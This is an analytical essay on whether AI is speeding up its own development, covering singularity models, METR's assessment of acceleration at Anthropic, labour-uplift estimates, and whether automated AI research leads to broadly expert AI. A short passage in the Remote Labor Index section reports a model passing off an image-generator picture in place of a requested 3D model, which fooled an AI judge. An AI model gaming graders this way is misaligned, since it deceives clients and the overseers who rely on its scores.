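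Ord proves that a singularity occurs in this setting if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in capability add up to an infinite one. Large gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies capability by 2^A. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total time is finite, and adding just 1/n to capability each generation is enough for a singularity.

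Consider a loop in which each generation doubles capability. If the doublings take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, infinitely many are complete by month 12. But if no generation can take less than one month, the doublings end at months 6, 9, 10.5, 11.5 and 12.5. Only four are complete by month 12, so capability has grown 16-fold:

| Shortest possible generation | Growth by month 12 | Growth by month 24 |
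|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite | – |
| One month | 16-fold | About 65,000-fold |
| Three months | 8-fold | 128-fold |

Forethought says it takes about three months to train a new model. The length of a generation matters, but even a fairly long one allows very fast progress. The table also assumes that each generation only doubles capability. If three-month generations instead multiplied capability by 2, then 4, then 16, growth would still be faster than exponential.

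Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. AI agents can rewrite the software around a model within seconds, but they would soon run out of improvements if the model stayed the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI replaced human researchers and shortened generation times, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

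This is a strong argument against a literal singularity, which few people expect, but it gives little reason to rule out a dangerously rapid transition. Ord himself notes that even a constant speed-up, which would not change the shape of the curve, could make AI research dangerously fast.

His analysis also implies that early data can't confirm or exclude a singularity without strong assumptions about later growth, because whether one occurs depends on the whole curve. Suppose a measure of capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, capability would be about 300 times higher after a year, but it would never reach infinity.

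Some measures could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If a system stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, its average time between failures becomes infinite, while its success rate rises only to 100 percent. Ord argues that METR's time horizon behaves similarly. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in METR's benchmark, but the system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

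### Efficiency and capability

Most of these models combine all improvements in AI into a single quantity. If that quantity is efficiency, the model implies that enough copies of a weak researcher can always replace a brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much AI achieves on those tasks with a given amount of computing power).

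An explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't do hold back everything else. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a similar effect in the wider economy. Its threshold for explosive growth, 13 percent of tasks automated, assumes the remaining tasks don't become bottlenecks, but the article adds that automating new tasks fast enough can offset bottlenecks.

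In Tadepalli's model, an explosion occurs only if both of these ratios are above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1−σ) × growth of research effort)

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, not how easily labour can replace experiments. Tadepalli says nobody has estimated this σ, and borrows a value of 0.61 from a model of economic growth. If AI did 90 percent of the tasks at no cost, the remaining tasks would limit research output to about 370 times its original level at σ = 0.61, but to 10 times at σ = 0.

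Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07 by dividing the yearly growth rate of efficiency (0.92) by that of staff at leading AI companies (0.86), both on a logarithmic scale. He estimates capability returns of 3.45 by converting growth in METR's time horizons into a decline in the share of work that only humans can do. That conversion is uncertain because it assumes that research tasks vary in length as METR's benchmark tasks do, and because the main estimate relies on just 15 benchmark tasks that take people more than four hours. With those 15 tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers that share to about 30 percent and the capability returns to about 1.4.

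When Tadepalli varies all the inputs to reflect their uncertainty, both ratios are above 1 in 49 percent of simulations. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose. His finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency has the lower returns in 80 percent of simulations.

The rate of efficiency growth accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. Tadepalli averages four estimates of it. Three are between 0.92 and 1.17 a year, but the fourth is 0.09 because it counts only improvements that help models of every size equally. Without the fourth estimate, the efficiency returns would rise from 1.07 to about 1.26, so the result is close to the threshold partly because that estimate is so low.

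The model also leaves out experiment compute, so it doesn't test the bottleneck that Epoch AI and Forethought disagree about. Counting experiment compute as part of past research effort would raise that effort's growth from 0.86 to about 1.15 and lower the efficiency returns to 0.8. Other omissions could make an explosion look less likely than it is. For example, if AI became better than any human at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as greater efficiency on that task, so it excludes an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

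The model also does not cover full automation, because in it some tasks always remain for humans. If AI could do all of them, the capability condition would no longer apply, but efficiency would still have to improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The AI researchers would also still have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments.

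## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

On November 5, 2026, METR released an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. METR could publish much of the data behind the doubling, but its conclusion about the cause is a judgement that relies heavily on evidence Anthropic removed from the public version.

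### The measured acceleration

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

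The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made roughly two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. The result depends on which models METR includes and how it analyses the benchmarks:

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
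|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's earlier calculation, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

Anthropic had published the figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its own higher figure to the inclusion of newer models that Anthropic has not released.

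Anthropic's unreleased models help distinguish a steeper trend from a single jump. Suppose a company's score rises by one point a month, jumps by eleven points when a new model arrives, then returns to one point a month. Over that year it gains 23 points instead of 12, which is 1.9 times the old rate, although the underlying pace hasn't changed. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could explain Claude Mythos this way, but thinks the unreleased models rule it out. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Three models in a few months make a single jump unlikely, but the record is too short to rule out several jumps close together.

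The drop to 1.4 when METR includes other developers is a bigger problem. METR says that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would suggest that 1.9 is an overestimate, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which it could have done without help from AI.

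Most of the METR staff on the project settled on a factor of about two, and wrote that they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may have been slower. But METR notes that the index has sometimes understated how quickly AI's real-world effects were growing.

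The exact factor matters to Anthropic because its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a threshold at two. Anthropic crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans by then to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is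 dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it had already done so. The measurements have an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3, so they can't show whether the speedup has reached two.

### How much of it AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the old pace is 1, a pace of 1.9 includes 0.9 of acceleration, and 80 percent of that is 0.72:

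1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is the figure that led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward. It combines two uncertain numbers:

| Overall acceleration | Speed-up from AI if it caused 80% | Speed-up from AI if it caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 1.15 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
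| 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 1.45 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 2 times |

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic used more compute each year, but it had also done so before the acceleration. Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree, a trove of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. The growth equation supports this for hiring, since the boost from a one-time increase in research effort fades.

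Breakthroughs are harder to dismiss, because a new method can start a faster trend as well as cause a jump. Epoch AI's data fitted best with separate trends for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Scores for reasoning models have risen two to three times as fast as those for ordinary models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so METR's baseline of March 2024 to October 2025 contains about eleven months of the slower trend and eight of the faster one. If the faster trend is 2.5 times as steep, progress after October 2025 would be about 1.5 times as fast as the baseline average, even if AI had contributed nothing to research. The jump that came with the first reasoning models would reduce this effect, and Epoch AI's trends describe the whole industry rather than Anthropic alone. Still, a change in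 training methods could account for a sizeable part of what METR measured. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and applies its 80 percent only to the acceleration as of October 2026.

However much AI contributes, it does so mostly by assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important stages of training, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic therefore has recursive self-improvement in the weak sense, in which humans still direct the work.

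Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. That is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether the figure should have been 50 percent. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish, who has seen the data, agreed with many of METR's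 conclusions but said it was hard to determine exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

A speed-up in researchers' labour produces a smaller speed-up in progress. Ryan Greenblatt models this relationship in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview. Under his strict definition, a fourfold uplift means that Anthropic would do equally well without any AI assistance if its employees could think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast.

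Let L be this uplift, and let C be experiment compute relative to its normal level. Greenblatt's rough estimates are:

pace of research = L^0.55 · C^0.45

pace of AI progress = 2/3 · (pace of research) + 1/3

The first formula is the production function from the debate about bottlenecks, with σ equal to 1. In the second, the final third is progress that comes from larger training runs, which continues at its old pace however fast the researchers work. If experiment compute stays at its normal level, the model gives these results:

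| Labour uplift | Pace of research | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 5.3 times | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.9 times |

To have made progress 1.7 times as fast, AI would have to make Anthropic's employees almost four times as fast at everything they do. When Greenblatt wrote the post, his best guess for the actual uplift was only about 1.55.

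The exponents are also guesses. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. The uplift needed to double the pace of progress is about 21-fold at 0.3 and 3.7-fold at 0.7. Anthropic had estimated that doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40-fold if the observed uplift was fourfold. Greenblatt was very sceptical of that estimate, under which even a large measured uplift would look safe.

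Cotra's estimate of the required labour uplift is higher than Greenblatt's because it allows for diminishing returns. Doubling overall progress through software alone requires software to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the labour uplift has to be roughly the square of the software speed-up. Cotra uses a slightly wider range for the speed-up, two to three times, because AI may not have caused all of it, and gets a labour uplift of four to nine times.

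That is enough only at the start, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so research effort has to grow faster to keep the new pace going. If doubling effort every year used to keep progress steady, sustaining twice the pace would require quadrupling it every year. Anthropic can't hire people that quickly, so the uplift from AI would have to keep rising. Cotra concludes that after months of accelerated progress the necessary uplift may be about ten, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

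Cotra notes that this is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff report. But she calculates how large the uplift must be by assuming that AI caused the acceleration, so her result can't be evidence that it did. The match would support her conclusion only if the staff reports were reliable.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that such calculations overlook experiment compute. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind within weeks. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of faster AI progress, but did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI did not speed up researchers. To explain progress that is 1.9 times as fast, AI would then have to make researchers 2.7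 times as fast, instead of 4.7 times.

Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly increased experiment compute above trend, because more productive researchers make better use of additional experiments. He expects this extra compute to explain about as much of the acceleration as labour uplift does. The argument has some force, but if Anthropic ran more experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused the extra experiments, and METR could reasonably count them as part of AI's contribution.

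A company can move chips from other uses to experiments only until it has few left to move, so the acceleration that comes from moving them would fade even if AI kept improving. METR saw no evidence that experiment compute, or any other bottleneck it considered, would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

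### Why self-reports mislead

Anthropic's staff gave their twelvefold estimate by reacting with emojis in informal Slack polls. It was an average for people using the most capable internal model, and was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

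Tadepalli tests claims of large uplift by working out what a company should be willing to give up to keep its AI. If AI made researchers seven times as fast, he calculates, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers or 91 percent of its experiment compute than its best AI. The compute figure follows from Greenblatt's formula, in which a sevenfold labour uplift almost exactly offsets a cut in compute to 9 percent. The headcount figure matches what you'd get if a team had to be four times as large to work twice as fast. By the same arithmetic, a twelvefold uplift would be worth more than 99 percent of the researchers or 95 percent of the compute. A company in that position would be close to having a SAR, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions by itself.

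OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the best available AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its headcount. Tadepalli converts both answers into an uplift of about 1.3, which would make AI progress only about 1.1 times as fast. These questions are better than asking people to estimate a multiple directly, because answering them requires people to consider what else the company needs.

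However, the survey does not measure the whole effect of AI, because its comparison leaves out what GPT-5.2 contributed. That model, which OpenAI released in December 2025, was already useful for research. If it alone made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total uplift would be about 2 and AI progress would be about 1.3 times as fast. OpenAI's researchers may also gain less from their models than Anthropic's do. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be slightly above 1.3.

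Even careful people can overstate their uplift, because the question of how much AI speeds up their work has several meanings. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours in a week, and agents also produce charts and side analyses that would have taken a person 400 hours. Without AI, the same output would have taken 440 hours, or 11 times as long. But if the researcher would have skipped most of the extra analyses without AI, the week's research was far less than 11 times as valuable as a week's research without it. Greenblatt therefore distinguishes the time AI saves on the work people now do from the uplift in his model.

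People may also generalise from their best days. Tadepalli wrote his review of METR's assessment in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a working week without AI. By that estimate, AI made him five times as fast on one piece of writing, but not in his job as a whole. He also suspects that how the question is asked affects the answers, since someone willing to report being "12 times" as productive might hesitate to claim the equivalent increase of 1,100 percent.

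The best-known evidence that developers can misjudge how AI affects their speed comes from a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects and could use AI on some tasks but not others. Tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although the developers thought it was making them faster. The slowdown is almost no guide to the AI of late 2026, but the misperception is more relevant because the developers were judging familiar work they had just done.

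*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's attempt to update the result with a larger trial that began in August 2025. METR judged the new results too unreliable to use. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who expected the greatest benefit stayed away, the trial would understate the average speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

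Better surveys could help, but companies have often published weak ones. In May 2026 METR reviewed how Anthropic's February risk report handled automated research, and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and cited its own earlier work on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. METR was equally sceptical in November, when the surveys would have supported its own conclusion.

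Counting output avoids relying on engineers' impressions of their own productivity. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had been constant from 2021 to 2024, but began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it. It rose faster in 2026 as Claude worked on its own for longer. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

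Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure is still informative. He calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. In a simple model that gives code a weight of one-third in research and everything else two-thirds, eight times the code doubles research output, since the cube root of 8 is 2. But if eight times as many lines were worth only three times as much, output would rise by 44 percent. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. In Greenblatt's model, even a twofold uplift would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast, though Kwa was describing the second quarter, before Anthropic had finished training the unreleased models that METR saw.

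### The case of Google DeepMind

If AI were the main source of progress, the company with the best internal models should pull ahead, because it would also have the best researchers. Tadepalli argues that Google DeepMind is a counterexample. Six months before he wrote, its best-known public model was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which looked far behind Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 Pro. By November, its new models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, scored extremely well on benchmarks. Nobody had shown that DeepMind had better internal AI than its rivals, and its published results on automating research looked more like OpenAI's than like what METR described at Anthropic.

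This is evidence against the idea that a small lead in AI research quickly becomes unbeatable. It is weaker evidence against AI speeding up research in general, because DeepMind's researchers use AI too, and a company that is behind can adopt methods that others have found. Companies' public models also lag behind their internal ones by different amounts. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind is probably still behind internally, and Anthropic's most capable models were still unreleased when METR did its work.

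## Whether automated AI research would lead to AI that is expert at everything

METR's assessment of Anthropic concerned AI research. Forecasts of superintelligence need a further step, because a company could have a SAR, which excels at AI research, and still lack TED-AI, which is expert at everything. The AI Futures Project thinks the gap could be very short, since it gives TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. If the SAR arrived in July 2027, TED-AI would have to follow in less than six months to meet that date. That is enough time to train about two new models in succession, at Forethought's estimate of three months each.

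Tadepalli objects that METR's findings are not evidence about whether automated AI research would lead to AI that is expert at everything. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI will automate AI research but doubt that expertise in everything else will follow, so nothing METR found at Anthropic should change their minds. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck at this point plausible but admits that he hasn't thought about it enough to argue for it. His objection therefore removes some of the support for TED-AI in 2027 without showing that the forecast is wrong. Mowshowitz also warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* against treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline scenario.

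### Why the step could be short

Many well-known forecasts assume that once AI can do AI research, it will quickly become expert in other fields. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) collects several of these forecasts and argues against them. *AI 2027* puts about a year between automated coding and AI that is vastly better than people at every cognitive task. In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines data centres of automated researchers that improve their algorithms until they can solve robotics and much else. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in a decade. Cotra, quoted in Mother Jones, expects the systems produced by the feedback loop to be able to "very quickly develop novel weapons".

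One argument for this view is that research skill is general. A SAR has to choose questions, plan months of work, interpret ambiguous results and decide when to give up. No automatic test scores these skills well, so a company that had built a SAR would already have partly solved the problem of training AI for messy work. But AI companies have unusually good material on AI research, because their own staff do it all day, and they have no comparable record of other work, such as running a hospital.

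Better learning algorithms would help in every field. A lawyer can become an expert after a few hundred cases, so it must be possible to learn from that few. If automated researchers found a way for AI to learn as efficiently as a person, it would need much less data than it does now, and its copies could pool what they learned. Ten thousand copies that each spent a week in a job would collect about 190 years of experience.

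An automated researcher could also build whatever was missing. Companies now improve models partly by having them practise in reinforcement learning environments. Reed cites Mechanize, which makes these environments, as saying that each one takes an engineer a week to build and is meant to fix a single observed failure. He takes this as a sign that progress is piecemeal and will stay so. But automated engineers would make engineering time abundant. If a company had 100,000 of them, and each did fifty times as much in a week as a human, as Patel estimates for AI researchers, they could build 5 million environments a week. It is harder to say whether they would know what success looks like in a field they had never worked in.

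### Reed's argument

Reed thinks they mostly wouldn't. He argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, which requires a supply of problems and some sign of whether each attempt worked. An AI that improved itself in an isolated data centre would have only its own tests to go by, so its scores would rise towards superintelligence while its abilities outside the laboratory did not. The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

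The internet has plenty of text about most jobs but few step-by-step records of people doing them. Code is an exception, because the program's text is the work itself. Reed compares training on text about jobs to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, on chess commentary instead of games. A model can write persuasive advice about a board game and still play it badly, because its training rewarded advice that reads well.

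The usual reply is that AI will learn from less data. Reed answers that if the relevant data don't exist, even a thousandfold improvement in learning from each example wouldn't help. That is true, but most professions have some relevant data. Law students, for example, start from textbooks and case reports, which AI companies also have, and learn the rest on the job. Reed could accept this, because he concludes that AI will have to learn on the job too. Much of the disagreement is then about how long that would take.

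Reed also doubts that simulations could replace real work. The people who build a simulated business have to decide how its customers behave, but often nobody knows what real customers want until they are offered something to buy. He credits the economist Friedrich Hayek with this idea and calls his own use of it speculative. His argument is most convincing for product design, politics and negotiation, where success depends on what other people want, and less convincing for engineering, since whether a bridge stands up depends on physics.

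Reed's argument is weakest on continual learning, the ability to keep learning while working. An AI with a superb learning method could be deployed knowing little about a job and catch up within days. Reed replies that researchers can't develop such a method without a diverse set of real problems to test it on. But they can train a model on some problems and measure how quickly it learns to solve others it hasn't seen. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles test something close to this, and models became far better at them during 2026. However, puzzles give quick and clear feedback, so a method that works well on them could still fail in a job where the results of a decision take months to appear.

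Reed expects superintelligence to arrive through slow and expensive deployment across the economy, or through AI companies recreating parts of the economy, for instance by building factories and paying workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He is therefore one of the sceptics Williams describes, who dispute the speed and evenness of progress but not its direction. AI companies have already begun deploying AI across the economy. If they have gathered most of the necessary experience by the time a SAR arrives, Reed's bottleneck may add little delay.

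### Evidence from paid work

Reed's argument implies that AI should improve slowly at work very different from coding, unless companies gather data on that work. The Remote Labor Index offers a partial test. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it consists of 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. The projects include floor plans, animated advertisements, jewellery designs and web apps. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026) reports that they took people 29 hours on average. Each AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well.

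| Date | Best result so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The score has doubled about every three months, which can't continue, because it would pass 100 percent in early 2027. The odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, have no upper limit. They rose 27-fold in thirteen months, from about 1 to 39 to about 7 to 10, and another 27-fold rise at the same pace would bring the score to 95 percent around the end of 2027. But that projection relies on Fable 5.2, which is far ahead of every other model. The same calculation with the runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3 percent, gives 74 percent. Both projections assume that the remaining projects are no harder to master than the odds suggest.

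Some of the rise came from better test conditions. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the July setup gave models up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result. The projects leave out manual work, conversations with clients and assignments that last for months.

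Even so, most of the improvement came after Reed published his essay in May, and it covers a lot of work unrelated to AI research. That counts against a strong version of his argument, in which skills outside coding barely improve, but it doesn't refute the version he defends. Companies may have trained their models on similar projects, and customers were using earlier models throughout, so we can't tell from the scores what an AI confined to a data centre would learn.

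The index's results are also a reason not to extrapolate METR's time horizons to all cognitive work. On these projects, a model's success rate does not fall as the time a professional needs increases. AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it still can't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly. The trend in the length of software tasks therefore can't be used to predict when AI will be able to do this mix of work.

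The Center's experiment with automatic grading supports Reed more directly. It built an AI judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would, and adjusted its strictness until it agreed with human evaluators about older models, at about 3 percent. On newer models the judge was much too generous:

| Model | Score from human evaluators | Score from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
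| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model the client wanted was crude. To catch this, a judge had to open the 3D model in the right software, which AI still does poorly. This happened even though the AI models had not been trained against the judge, and such training would have rewarded more tricks of this kind. Reed expects an isolated data centre to go wrong in this way. The judge still ranked the AI models almost correctly, so an AI company could use one to tell which of two versions is better, at least until training began to exploit it.

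Grading is also difficult in software. Reed cites evidence that human maintainers would reject almost half the code changes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, addresses this by grading changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1 percent. Models have had the most practice in coding, so this score is a reason to doubt that the rest of the economy will be easy. The same announcement lists achievements in other fields, such as three working electronic devices that the model designed from scratch and two open problems that it solved in black-hole physics. These show that its abilities extend well beyond AI research, but the list doesn't show how often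 it fails.

Epoch AI tested models on the work of its own staff, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models earned 65 percent of the available marks on average. An earlier attempt to automate one researcher's job had failed on every task. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, although two of them led its capability index. Epoch AI is one small research organisation, but its result shows that a model can lead general benchmarks and still fall short of an employer's standard.

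### Judgement that nobody can score automatically

In the November tests, models designed evaluations that METR's staff judged useless. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Yet METR also rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two judgments can both be right if models can design competent evaluations that METR still wouldn't use. Kinniment and colleagues likewise found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. The speed of that improvement is much less clear, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

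OpenAI's internal data don't fit the simple rule that AI is best at tasks a computer can check. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives estimated success rates of 69 percent on communication tasks, 58 percent on analysis and 43 percent on building research infrastructure, which is the closest of the three to ordinary coding. The comparison is loose because the tasks may differ in difficulty, and a colleague may accept a mediocre message where mediocre code would fail. OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments. A SAR needs both, so difficulty with messy work could delay the SAR as well as TED-AI. A SAR's arrival would therefore be some evidence that companies can train judgement without automatic scores.

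### Results that take years

Some information takes time to obtain, no matter how good the researcher is. If AI proposed hypotheses faster than laboratories could test them, testing would limit the pace of research.

In Garicano's example, each cancer drug would still need years of clinical trials. If the trials for one drug took four years, only two full rounds could be run one after the other in a decade, though companies could run many trials at once. Amodei's forecast for biology therefore requires that most of the progress can happen in parallel, or that AI finds ways to learn the same things without full trials.

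Slow trials are likely to hold back superintelligence in medicine, and its effects on patients, more than they hold back TED-AI. Human experts also have to wait for results, so an AI could be the world's best drug developer while its drugs were still in testing. But to go far beyond the experts, it would need to know things about the body that nobody has measured yet.

### From expert AI to economic growth

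Economists argue more generally that when an economy needs many kinds of work and one kind can't easily replace another, total output depends mostly on the work that improves least. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described a related effect, in which spending shifts towards whatever remains slow and expensive to produce.

Suppose that half of all spending initially goes to tasks that AI improves. Output of those tasks grows 30 percent a year, and output of the rest grows 1 percent. Let σ, which here measures how easily one kind of task can replace the other, be 0.5. Total output grows by about 14 percent in the first year but by less than 3 percent in the eleventh. Output of the AI-improved tasks still grows 30 percent a year, but they have become so cheap that they account for only about 7 percent of spending, so further gains in them add little to total output.

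The argument loses its force if AI keeps taking over the slow tasks. With the same σ, suppose that AI supplies the tasks it can do in unlimited amounts while the supply of all the others stays fixed:

| Share of spending on tasks that AI takes over | Total rise in output |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 5% |
| 50% | 2-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold |

Workers who moved into the remaining tasks would raise these figures. Growth depends on how fast the remaining share of tasks shrinks. If it shrank by a quarter every year, output would grow by a third every year, which exceeds the 30 percent that one common definition of explosive growth requires. If it shrank by 2 percent a year, output would grow by only about 2 percent. TED-AI would take over cognitive work but not manual work, so sustaining the faster rate would also require capable robots.

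The measured effects so far are small by comparison. In the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten executives had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity. Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than the list of benchmarks on which it beats people.

That is good evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy. It can't yet refute the forecasts of explosive growth, because those forecasts are about AI that can do most tasks, and the systems of 2026 can't. In the table, automating 5 percent of the economy's work raises output by only about 5 percent in total. If adoption were spread over several years, a gain of that size would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in productivity. Both sides should therefore expect small effects today, whether AI takes over the remaining tasks within a few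 years or over decades.

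## What measurements would tell the views apart

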